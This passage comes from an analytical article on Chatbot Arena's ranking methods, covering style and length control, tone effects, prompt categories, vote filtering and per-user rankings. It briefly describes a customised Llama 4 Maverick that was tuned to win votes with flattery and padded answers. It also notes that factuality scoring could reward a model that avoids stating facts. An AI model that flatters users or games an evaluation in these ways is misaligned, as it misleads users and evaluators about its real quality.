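Style control began as an option that users still had to switch on in April 2025, but it had become the usual view by late August. On 26 August, Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard, where the plain Bradley-Terry model became the default because style affected votes differently there. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference still labelled the style-controlled text table the default view in October 2026, so the current headline scores already include the correction.

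*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied the same idea to an automatic judge. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with a length term, then predicted each win rate with the length difference set to zero. Before this correction, asking the reference model for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, so the improvement suggests that length influenced GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than Arena users' votes, though it may have influenced those votes too.

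### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and labelled the chatbot's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Length remained the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.238. The tone coefficients were much smaller:

| Feature | With length and formatting | Emojis and tone only |
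|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Friendly answers did better than neutral ones, but emojis had almost no effect of their own once the regression included tone.

The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 98 Elo points, while their regression coefficients differ by about 0.054, or 9 points before any rescaling. Even if rescaling tripled that difference, most of the 98 points would remain unexplained. If stronger models tend to be more cheerful, raw win rates will overstate the effect of a cheerful tone. Cheerful answers may also be longer. The regression controls for both model strength and length.

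Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for hostility, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for chatbots that complied.

The tone labels also overlap with correctness. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The correct number is one, but the chatbot corrects the user's wording and then arrives at seven. A voter could reject the chatbot's answer for its tone, its arithmetic or both. The example of a very negative answer is a blunt but correct statement that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. The coefficient for a negative tone may therefore partly measure how much voters penalize wrong answers, and a model that firmly corrects false premises may be labelled negative.

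### The customised Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena. But the version on Arena was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta released to the public. An audit later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the launch.

After complaints from users, the organisers published more than 2,000 of the customised version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. A reader quoted by the blog thezvi complained that almost every answer opened by praising the user's question, and that simple questions often drew replies of more than 1,000 words. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that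 this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". They promised to tighten their policies and test the public version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

Style control moved the customised version of Maverick from second place to fifth. Its score with style control was 1307, compared with the 1417 that Willison quotes Meta as advertising. These scores can't be compared directly because they come from separate fits, and only differences between models within one fit are meaningful. If Maverick alone had lost 110 points, it would probably have fallen much further than fifth, so its rivals' scores must have dropped too.

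The gap between fifth place and 32nd has at least two possible explanations. The customised version may have gained votes through habits that the four features don't capture, such as praising the user. When LMArena added tone and emojis to the regression, the customised Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose, which gives this explanation some support. Or the customised version may have given more useful answers, since it was a different model and customisation can change substance as well as style. Ranking both versions under style control would narrow the question, but only comparing the content of their answers could settle it. The 27 places also exaggerate the difference in strength, since many models' scores were very close together, according to The Decoder.

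### When length carries quality

Suppose voters care only about useful details, and each extra detail lengthens an answer by the same proportion. A model includes enough extra details to earn a 50-point lead over its rivals. Because length tracks detail perfectly, the regression can explain the votes through length alone, and style control wrongly removes the whole lead. If voters instead ignored the details and preferred longer answers, the votes, lengths and fitted scores would be the same, but removing the lead would be correct. More votes of the same kind could not show which group of voters Arena has.

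LMSYS acknowledged that an answer's length may be confounded with its quality. For instance, a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the causal path from the model to the vote, and choose to remove the part of a model's success that comes through length.

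Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that it can be impossible to separate the effect of length from that of quality. They study AI judges that compare individual answers, each with an unknown quality and a fixed length. Suppose the judge's choice depends on quality plus a coefficient c times length. For any number δ, adding δ times its length to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons therefore give no evidence about how much of an answer's success comes from length. In tests with real AI judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no such evidence. Any single "debiased" score that software reports depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

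Arena avoids this exact failure because it estimates one score per model, not one per answer, and a model's answers vary in length. They also vary in quality, so the length coefficient measures taste alone only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, relative to the answers they compete with. That seems doubtful, because a model may write more when it knows more about a subject, and a refusal or a failed attempt may be short.

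How much harm this does depends on how strongly quality and length are correlated. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, correcting for length helped when the correlation was low and hurt when it was high. The turning point was near 0.45 in their main simulation and ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across set-ups. Even when the judge had no bias, the regression estimated one, so the correction reduced the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

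Tests against human judgments gave mixed results. LLMBar consists of paired answers with human verdicts, and in some pairs the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these, correcting GPT-4o mini's choices for length and format raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement hardly changed, going from 94% to 93%. Xu and colleagues fitted this correction to the human verdicts, so it could account for when length was misleading. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality ratings, they made the correction without using the ratings. Longer summaries tended to be rated higher there, and the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43%.

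Arena's case is somewhere between these, and nobody has measured where. One way to find out would be to compare versions of the same content written at two lengths, since any consistent preference must come from presentation. Xu and colleagues built such pairs for four AI judges, and the comparisons did contain evidence about length, which increased as they added more content.

A cheaper check uses a small set of trusted judgments and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons per set, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But with 40 comparisons, it applied only 59% of the corrections that would have helped. Arena could similarly test whether plain or style-controlled scores better predict the choices of experts like the Berkeley graduate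 students. The result would not necessarily show which ranking suits ordinary users.

### Features missing from the regression

Word count is a rough measure of what impresses a judge. When Xu and colleagues added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to an answer, GPT-4o mini preferred the longer version every time, but when they padded answers with obvious filler, it preferred the shorter ones. It favored answers that appeared to have substance. If people respond similarly, a developer could train a model to sound thorough without making its answers much longer, and correcting for token count would miss most of the resulting advantage in votes.

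A regression could also control for other features, such as praise, confidence, humour and the speed at which an answer appears. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Each added control removes one possible bias but may also remove some merit. A control for confidence, for example, would discount it in right answers, where it is useful, as well as in wrong ones, where it is misleading.

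An omitted feature can distort a fit even when it favours no model in particular. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines AI judges that tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Its method gives each judge a sensitivity, which measures how strongly the judge's choices respond to differences in quality. A judge might pick the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If every pair appears equally often in both orders, neither model gains from this habit. But quality then has little influence on the judge's choices, so a regression without a term for position estimates the judge's sensitivity at about 36% of its true value and makes the judge look poor at telling good answers from bad.

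For answers of nearly equal quality, the sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the judge's chance of choosing the first answer minus its chance of choosing the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The formula closely matched the results for 15 real AI judges on questions that Liu and colleagues had held back when estimating position effects. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with both human and AI verdicts, the regression without position ranked Claude v1 first. When position was added, it ranked GPT-4 first, as the human votes did.

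The change of leader is less worrying for Arena. Liu and colleagues' method gives more influence to judges with higher sensitivity, so errors in sensitivity can alter the ranking, but Arena doesn't assign sensitivities to individual voters. Omitting a feature that affects all models alike would mostly shrink the gaps between their scores, and only slightly for the effects measured so far. For example, if each model's answers were one standard deviation longer than its opponent's half the time and one standard deviation shorter the other half, leaving length out would shrink a 100-point lead to about 98.5 points, using LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249.

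Unequal exposure to the feature matters far more. If one model's answers are consistently a standard deviation longer than its opponents', leaving length out of the regression adds about 43 points to its score. Length influenced the AI judges in this study much less than position did. On prompts and answers from Arena, adding position to the regression reduced its prediction error by 14%, while adding length reduced it by 1%. These judges favored an answer for its position far more strongly than most people probably would, so the comparison is weak evidence of the relative size of the two effects in Arena's votes.

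### One coefficient for every prompt and voter

Style control applies the same coefficient to every battle in a fit, but a user may welcome a long answer when asking for an explanation and not when asking for a date. The effects of style differ between kinds of use, as Arena's decision to leave style control off by default for search shows, and the "Roast me" prompts suggest that the effects of tone do too.

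Suppose doubling an answer's length adds 80 points on requests for explanation and nothing on quick questions, and that each kind makes up half the prompts. The fitted coefficient will be roughly 40 points per doubling. Suppose also that two models are equally good apart from length, but one doubles the length of its explanations and the other doubles the length of its answers to quick questions. Without style control, the first gains about 40 points on average and the second gains nothing. Style control deducts about 20 points from each, since both write at double length half the time. The 40-point gap between them remains, even though it comes entirely from length.

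Separate regressions for each kind of prompt would solve this problem, but each would have fewer votes. Differences between voters are harder to handle. If half the voters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the average coefficient is close to zero. Length would then appear not to matter, even though it influenced every vote. A model's score would depend on which half voted more often in its battles, and controlling for length would not correct this.

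### Do polished answers hide errors?

The main worry about style is that it may distract voters from mistakes. In 2026, Arena began to check for mistakes directly. It took a random sample of battles, extracted the factual claims that a web search could verify, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. The text sample covered about 130,000 battles and more than 1.3 million claims. Answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true, which works out to about 0.65 false claims per answer.

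Arena then computed a second set of scores, in which the answer with the higher average probability of truth wins the battle. These factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with the scores from human votes. When Arena gave factuality more weight, most of the models that users liked best fell. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

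This is good evidence that votes are a poor guide to factual accuracy, but weaker evidence that style is the cause. The first conclusion fits the earlier finding that expert judges with a search engine widened GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13b. Voters may overlook an error because the answer looks polished, or because checking it takes several minutes and they know little about the subject. To separate these explanations, Arena would need to compare how often voters prefer a false answer when it is elaborately formatted and when it is plain. The published results compare whole models and don't separate errors by style.

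The factuality scores can favour short answers because they average the truth of an answer's claims rather than count the true ones. An answer with 19 true claims and one false claim averages 95% and narrowly loses to an answer with a single true claim, although most readers would learn more from the first. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats a false one, so a model could score well by avoiding facts. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise such evasion and offers an optional combined ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%. The default ranking still depends on votes alone.

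Arena presents claim checking as an alternative to treating style as a sign of hidden errors. It argues that rewarding good formatting and prose "is not an incorrect thing to do", because clear communication is part of a chatbot's job. Checking claims avoids penalising a correct answer for being well organised, but it catches only errors that a web search can expose. About a quarter of the text battles contained no checkable claim in either answer. For a poem, advice or a judgment about which argument is stronger, the regression on style is still the only correction that Arena applies.

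## Vote records broken down by prompt

Arena has published samples of its votes with the prompts attached. Researchers can sort these records by language or task, fit a separate ranking to each group and see whether the order of the models changes.

### What users ask

In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 text conversations, with votes from 17 April to 25 July, alongside *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. *mR3* (2025), a paper on training AI judges for many languages, counted 126 languages in the release. English made up 52% of the conversations, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%. These shares reflect who visits the site rather than who might use a chatbot, since far more people speak Chinese than Polish.

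The mix of languages also changes quickly. The 2025 audit of Arena found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024 but made up only 7% of the July release, so its share appears to have halved within months. A model with weak Russian would have been at a greater disadvantage that December than the following summer.

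The figures for tasks include only votes cast on the redesigned site, which opened on 27 May. They count only the first vote in each session, so that long sessions don't get extra weight.

| Category | Share of prompts | Change expected from a new labelling model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | +20% |
| Coding | 25.8% | – |
| Instruction following | 21.0% | −50% |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% | – |
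| Long queries | 13.5% | – |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | 0% |
| Maths | 6.9% | −4% |

The shares add up to 134% because a prompt can belong to several categories. A long request to fix a difficult program may fall into the hard, long and coding categories.

LMArena reported that hard prompts and coding had grown since the spring, while instruction following, maths and creative writing had shrunk. But an AI model assigns many of these category labels, and LMArena had switched from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek V3. It tested both against labels from four other large models, counting a prompt as part of a category if at least two of the four agreed. Llama found 89% of the instruction-following prompts, but only 57% of its instruction-following labels were correct. DeepSeek found 70% of the prompts, and 89% of its labels were correct.

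The share of prompts that a model labels as belonging to a category equals the true share, times the proportion of genuine cases it finds, divided by the proportion of its labels that are right. For instruction following, this is 1.57 times the true share with Llama and 0.79 times with DeepSeek, so switching from Llama to DeepSeek would halve the labelled share even if users asked exactly the same things. LMArena gives the new model as the main reason for the fall. By the same calculation, DeepSeek would label 20% more prompts as hard than Llama, so some of the reported growth in hard prompts may also come from the change of model. The decline in creative writing looks real, because both models would label the same share of any given set of prompts as creative writing.

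### Repeated prompts

About 20% of single-turn prompts between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates, according to the 2025 audit, and 7.3% of December's prompts recurred word for word in January. Repeated prompts get extra weight in the ranking, and developers who train on old Arena prompts see some future ones in advance.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* used a looser test on 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings were similar enough. About 75% of a day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day. The remaining quarter includes rewordings as well as exact copies, so it isn't comparable with the audit's 7.3%. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched questions from popular benchmarks.

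Some of the repeats are greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data. Others come from users who submit the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Arena welcomes this because the same person then judges more models, but it also means that a persistent user's question can count many times.

Users also repeat questions known to trip models up, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". These questions cluster around launches. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of fresh prompts dropped and the strawberry question was among the most common. Because a new model collects its first votes during launch week, its early score depends more on trick questions than an older model's score does, since the older model's votes come from many months.

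### Filtering changes the mix

On 14 July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One removes about 10% of votes to limit repeated prompts, and the other flags fewer than 4% for questions about a model's name. The repetition filter counts how often each unique prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of conversations for each of the most frequent 0.5%. It finds copies by hashing, which gives identical texts the same short code, so a reworded strawberry question counts as a new prompt.

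Arena uses an AI model to label conversations in which the user tries to learn which model is answering. Arena then drops these conversations and any associated with them.

The filter for name questions protects the anonymity of battles, but most of the votes removed by the filter for repeats are valid, since people do greet chatbots and ask popular questions. Arena discards the surplus to get a more varied set of prompts, which is a reasonable aim but also a decision about what the ranking should measure. If the discarded votes were a tenth of the total, and model A won 70% of them and half of the rest, removing them would erase a 14-point rating lead.

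In August 2025, a Google image model nicknamed nano-banana drew many people to Arena who wanted pictures, and some typed their requests in modes where no model could generate images. Arena began filtering these requests out of its vision and text rankings in September. In October, it tightened its definition of coding to exclude prompts that merely resembled code. It applied the new definition to old votes as well, so the coding ranking could change without any new votes.

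In January 2026, Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply its filters more consistently. Rankings barely changed, though scores fluctuated more where there were few votes, so modest corrections to the filters seem to matter little at present. This result doesn't show how much the original removal of repeated prompts changed the rankings.

### Rankings for categories and experts

Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* explains that a prompt joins a category if it meets enough of the items on that category's checklist. Arena ranks models within a category by applying its usual method to that category's conversations alone. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the category for hard prompts, which covers about a third of all prompts. In November 2025, Arena added eight occupational categories and Arena Expert, which covers 5.5% of prompts, chosen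 for specificity and depth of reasoning.

Model rankings can change a great deal on expert prompts. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores from 1 December 2025, with style control on. Across all prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 by five points, 1460 to 1465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440, so it should win 65% of battles between the two.

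Only 5.5% of prompts are expert prompts, so Opus 4.5's advantage over Grok 4.1 on them barely affects the overall ranking. If that share doubled to 11% and nothing else changed, Opus 4.5 would narrowly overtake Grok 4.1 overall.

The size of the gain is less certain than it looks from the two scores. Opus 4.5 joined the text leaderboard on 26 November, five days before the date of the data, and about one vote in 18 would have been on an expert prompt. A model with 300 expert battles has an interval of roughly ±40 points. The gain for Opus 4.5 was also the largest among 139 models, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. A new set of votes would probably still show a gain, but a smaller one.

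Arena also compared groups of models, which gives steadier figures. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on all prompts, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower. But newer models from several companies also did better on expert prompts than older ones, and thinking models tend to be newer, so age may explain part of the 24-point gap. Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts without thinking (85 points) than with it (52 points).

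Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but it selects the prompts by their content and doesn't check the qualifications of the people who wrote them. Harder prompts could widen the gaps even if the voters were no more demanding. The category changes the prompts and probably the voters too, and the votes alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Category scores are hard to combine because the categories overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) presents a method that could rank models on each task and then combine the results, but because of this overlap it applies the method only to the July 2025 votes as a whole. A company that wants a ranking based half on coding and half on creative writing can't simply average the two published scores either, because some prompts belong to both categories and neither table shows how the models perform on the kind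 of coding prompts the company uses.

### Would five rankings be better than one?

Moondra and colleagues argue that a single ranking misrepresents most voters. They used 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties from the July 2025 release, which covered 52 models and 116 languages, and excluded "both are bad" votes. They grouped the votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these, and fitted a ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. This gave 389 rankings, including the global one.

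The paper's first measure of disagreement is the share of votes that cancel, where a vote for A over B cancels a vote for B over A. It finds that 72% of decisive votes cancel (the abstract says nearly two-thirds), which means the more popular model in a pair still wins 64% of decisive votes on average. A high share does not by itself show that groups of voters differ, because votes between two equally good models would nearly all cancel even if every group had the same preferences.

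The paper also reports that the top 50 models on Arena's site in May 2026 were within 50 points of each other, which it converts to a 53% chance that the first beats the fiftieth. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means a 57% chance. The paper's figure is lower because its conversion uses powers of e instead of powers of 10. Even 57% is a slim advantage, but the scores may be close because the models are similarly good.

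Comparing the rankings gives more direct evidence. The global top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. But xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, 16 days before the data end, so it can have had only a few battles in those languages. Large moves in the smaller languages can easily be chance, because a language with 1% of these votes would supply about 42 battles per model, giving an interval of around ±105 points. Polish, with 10%, would supply about 420, giving an interval of ±33.

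Small samples also affect the paper's main comparison. Rankings for a language predicted the votes in that language much more sharply than the global ranking did, while rankings for a task were only slightly better than the global one. Moondra and colleagues conclude that language drives the disagreement, but they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free differences between scores, so it could match most votes in a group of 50 even if the voters had tossed coins. Task groups are large and combinations of language and task are small, so chance alone would make the task rankings look less sharp than the others.

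As a remedy, the paper proposes a portfolio, a short list of rankings that together cover almost every vote. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the losing model at most a chance λ of winning. At λ = 0.35, for example, it must have given the winner at least a 65% chance. One way to build the list is to take the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. At one threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

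This is weaker evidence for five groups of voters than it seems. If five orderings of the models were drawn at random, and each gave a clear winner in every pair, each would match about half the votes. About 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 96.9% of votes would then match at least one of the five. Two orderings would be enough to cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other. Coverage rises this easily because the ranking for each vote is chosen after the winner is known.

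The rankings selected at λ = 0.35 add to the doubt. They come from votes in Thai, in Dutch on creativity, in Japanese on maths, in Arabic on code and in Romanian on domain knowledge. None comes from votes in English, which make up about half the total. The same paper's portfolio of six models covers 61% of votes, compared with 21% for the global top six, but that estimate relies on the same group rankings.

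A model's standing could still plausibly depend heavily on language, since developers train their models on very different amounts of text in each. A better test would use the prompt's language and task to choose a ranking before looking at the vote, then check that ranking's predictions on votes left out of the fit. If the language rankings still predicted votes best, a Polish reader would have good reason to consult the Polish table first.

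### Predicting scores for a single prompt

The narrowest possible category is one prompt. Nobody can fit a ranking to it directly, because Arena's prompts almost never reach more than one pair of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes of a dataset with 128,287 comparisons. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system that Arena's researchers introduced in 2025, fills the gap by prediction. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes it as a model trained on past votes to estimate which model users would prefer on a given prompt. It takes a prompt x and predicts a score for every model, so that

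P(A beats B on x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(x) − b(x)))).

Votes on thousands of Python questions can thus inform the scores for a Python question that nobody has asked before.

A buyer could use these predictions to rank models for their own mix of prompts. They would collect a representative sample of their prompts, perhaps from customer-service records, and predict the win rate for every pair of models on each prompt. They would then average each pair's win rates across the sample and fit one Bradley-Terry score per model to the averages.

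Averaging the scores themselves would be simpler but can give a different order. Suppose A leads B by 400 points on 30% of prompts and trails by 150 on the other 70%. A's average lead is 15 points. But A wins 91% of battles in the first group and 30% in the second, so it wins 48% overall, which puts B 14 points ahead. Average scores suit a buyer who wants A's large lead to count for more, while average win rates suit one who cares how often users would prefer each model.

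*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) applies a coarser version of this idea to Arena's votes. It sorts prompts by meaning into 30 non-overlapping clusters and fits scores within each. It then reweights the clusters, changing no cluster's weight by more than a factor of five and keeping each model's average score the same. Win rates can still change, because they depend on how a model's leads are spread across prompts as well as on their average.

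Predicted scores are least reliable where votes are scarce. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with five older models and an Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes. They let each model's score rise or fall in a straight line with prompt length. As prompts got longer, the order changed and the uncertainty grew, and beyond a certain length the votes couldn't establish an order among several of the models. A hospital or law firm that works with long, specialised documents might have prompts in that range.

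New models pose a similar problem, since the system needs votes on a model before it can learn where that model is strong. The system also predicts what Arena's voters would prefer on the buyer's prompts, which may differ from what the buyer's own staff want.

A prompt-specific score still assumes that one number per model describes all voters. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. For each prompt or task, they imagine a game in which two players each choose a model, or a lottery over several, to try to win users' votes. The winners are the models that a player would use in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. If one model beats every rival head to head, it is the only winner in the basic version of the game. In the earlier three-model example, this rule picks A, which wins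 both its match-ups, while a Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights puts B first. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule returns all three.

Someone who only needs an answer can use a router instead of an averaged ranking. Arena released one called Max in February 2026. It was built on more than five million votes and sends each prompt to the model it predicts will respond best.

### The chats that became battles

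On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from interrupted direct chats, which changed the mix of prompts. In a direct chat, the visitor chooses one model to talk to. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. According to Arena's help page (2026), the user votes and then returns to the direct chat. Over the following month, Arena also planned to add the votes it had already collected.

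The new votes considerably raised the daily total, which narrowed the confidence intervals. Their prompts were longer and harder, and came with earlier conversation. Arena discarded battles that the user skipped, so each new vote records a winner.

A lack of ties can widen the gaps between scores, as it does in the text table without ties. Suppose A wins 45% of ordinary battles with B, B wins 30% and the rest are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A leads by about 52 points. If the users who would have called a tie skip the vote instead, A wins 60% of the remaining battles and leads by 70 points, even though nobody's opinion of either model has changed.

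To correct for the two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company behind the earlier turns, Arena added terms to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document rankings. Leaving out the style terms, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁D + γ₂S))).

Here A is the model on the left, and D is 1 for a battle that began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise. Arena doesn't state the values of S, but the natural choice is 1 if only A shares a developer with the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. Arena did not publish the size of either coefficient, γ₁ or γ₂.

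The preference for the left-hand response has less effect on the order of the models, because it favours none of them if Arena assigns sides at random. But it may be a sign that some people voted carelessly because they wanted to return to their chat. Adjusting the ranking for the average preference wouldn't restore the information missing from those votes.

The advantage for a shared developer is more serious because users choose which models they chat with. If 40% of direct chats were with one company's models and the advantage were worth 30 points, its models would gain about 12 points on average in these battles. A company with 2% of the chats would gain less than one point.

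A similar effect had appeared in ordinary battles a year earlier. About 30% of the votes in the July 2025 release came from later rounds of a conversation, in which a new pair of models received the previous winning answer as context. When LMArena included these votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the public version of Llama 4 Maverick rose. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell less when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

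One explanation is that a model continues more smoothly from text like its own. Another is that a user who chose a Gemini model, or had just voted for one, likes Gemini's answers, in which case the new term removes a real preference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by assigning the model for the earlier turns at random, without letting the user choose it or vote on it.

Neither term corrects for the change in prompts. A model's scores from April and June 2026 average over different questions, so its score can rise or fall even if neither the model nor anyone's opinion of it changed. The new votes also confound comparisons within the June table, because models that Arena retired before March have none of these votes, while models launched after 12 May can have them from the start.

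Holding one model's score fixed doesn't solve this. For its charts of scores over time, LMArena fixed the score of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured the others relative to it. If harder prompts put Mixtral at a greater disadvantage, every stronger model appears to improve.

Arena could measure the effect by taking the models with plenty of both kinds of vote and ranking them separately on each kind. If the two rankings agreed, combining the votes would do little harm. Outsiders can use the full leaderboard history, which Arena released in April 2026, to help trace how published scores moved that spring. But new models and ordinary votes were arriving in the same weeks, which makes the effect harder to isolate.

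## Studies that know who voted

Researchers can sort Arena's published votes by prompt but not by the voter's age, country, occupation or other traits, because the public records don't include them. An early release from 2023 identifies users only by number, so a researcher can tell only whether two votes came from the same person. The language of a prompt is a weak substitute for this information, since an English prompt may come from Lagos, Delhi or Ohio.

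### Weighting voters to match a population

Post-stratification is the usual way to correct for voters who don't represent the target population. It weights groups of voters to match their known shares of that population. This requires knowing which group each voter belongs to, so nobody can do it with Arena's data alone.

Suppose people under 35 cast 80% of the votes between models A and B but make up only 30% of the population of interest. A wins 60% of the younger group's votes and 40% of the older group's. Without weighting, A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the vote and leads by 42 Elo points. If each group is weighted by its share of the population, A wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% and trails by 28 Elo points.

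Each younger vote gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each older vote 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so one older vote counts about as much as nine younger ones. A thousand votes weighted this way estimate A's win rate only about as precisely as 390 votes from a sample with the right age mix.

The calculation assumes that older voters resemble older people who don't vote. If the older people who visit the site are unusually keen on technology, and older people in general would choose A only 30% of the time, the true figure is 39% and A trails by 78 points. Weighting by age doesn't reveal this error. It also changes the mix of prompts if older users ask about different things.

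### A separate ranking for each user

A user number does let researchers group votes by person. Of the 13,383 users in the 2023 release, 115 had voted in at least 25 battles. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a ranking of up to 20 models to each of these users' votes. They compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They left out models that the user had never judged.

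| | Bradley-Terry | Running Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall order | 0.043 | 0.432 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.009 to 0.095 | 0.387 to 0.478 |
| Range across users | −0.547 to 0.747 | −0.317 to 0.903 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude from the Bradley-Terry column that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users. But both columns come from the same votes. If most users' tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, Elo scores computed from those votes would not correlate with it at 0.43 on average. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each user's scores towards the aggregate, but it is hard to see how, since those scores all start at 1000 and are calculated only from that user's votes.

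A more likely reason is that the two methods treat models with very few battles differently. A model that has won every battle has no finite Bradley-Terry score, so a model that won its only battle can rank above one that won nine out of ten. The running Elo rating that Gârbacea and colleagues used limits how far a single battle can move a model. One win against an equal opponent adds 16 points, while nine wins followed by a loss, all against opponents rated 1000, add about 100.

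Even the Elo figure may mostly reflect a shortage of votes. The 115 users asked 59 different questions on average. With 20 models and one battle per question, each model appears about six times per user. A score estimated from six battles has a standard error of about 140 points, even if the opponents' strengths are known exactly. If all users had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, a typical user's scores would correlate with the true ones at about 100/√(100² + 142²) = 0.58, and those of a user with only 25 battles at about 0.41. An average of 0.43 would then be little evidence of personal taste. If the standard deviation of the true scores were 150 points, the two correlations would rise to 0.73 and 0.56, and an average of 0.43 would look more like real disagreement.

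A baseline showing the correlation to expect from people with no tastes of their own would settle the matter. For a user with 40 battles, this would mean drawing 40 at random from everyone's pooled votes, preferably between the same pairs of models, fitting a ranking in the same way and correlating it with the overall order. The process would be repeated many times for every user. The paper doesn't include this test and compares the correlations only with zero, the value for someone voting at random.

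Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a network to predict a user's scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Its error was 12% lower for Bradley-Terry and 35% lower for Elo than when everyone was given the average scores. That would be better evidence of real differences between users, but the test covered only 18 of them, and the search for the best network used the same 18.

### HUMAINE and its recruited voters

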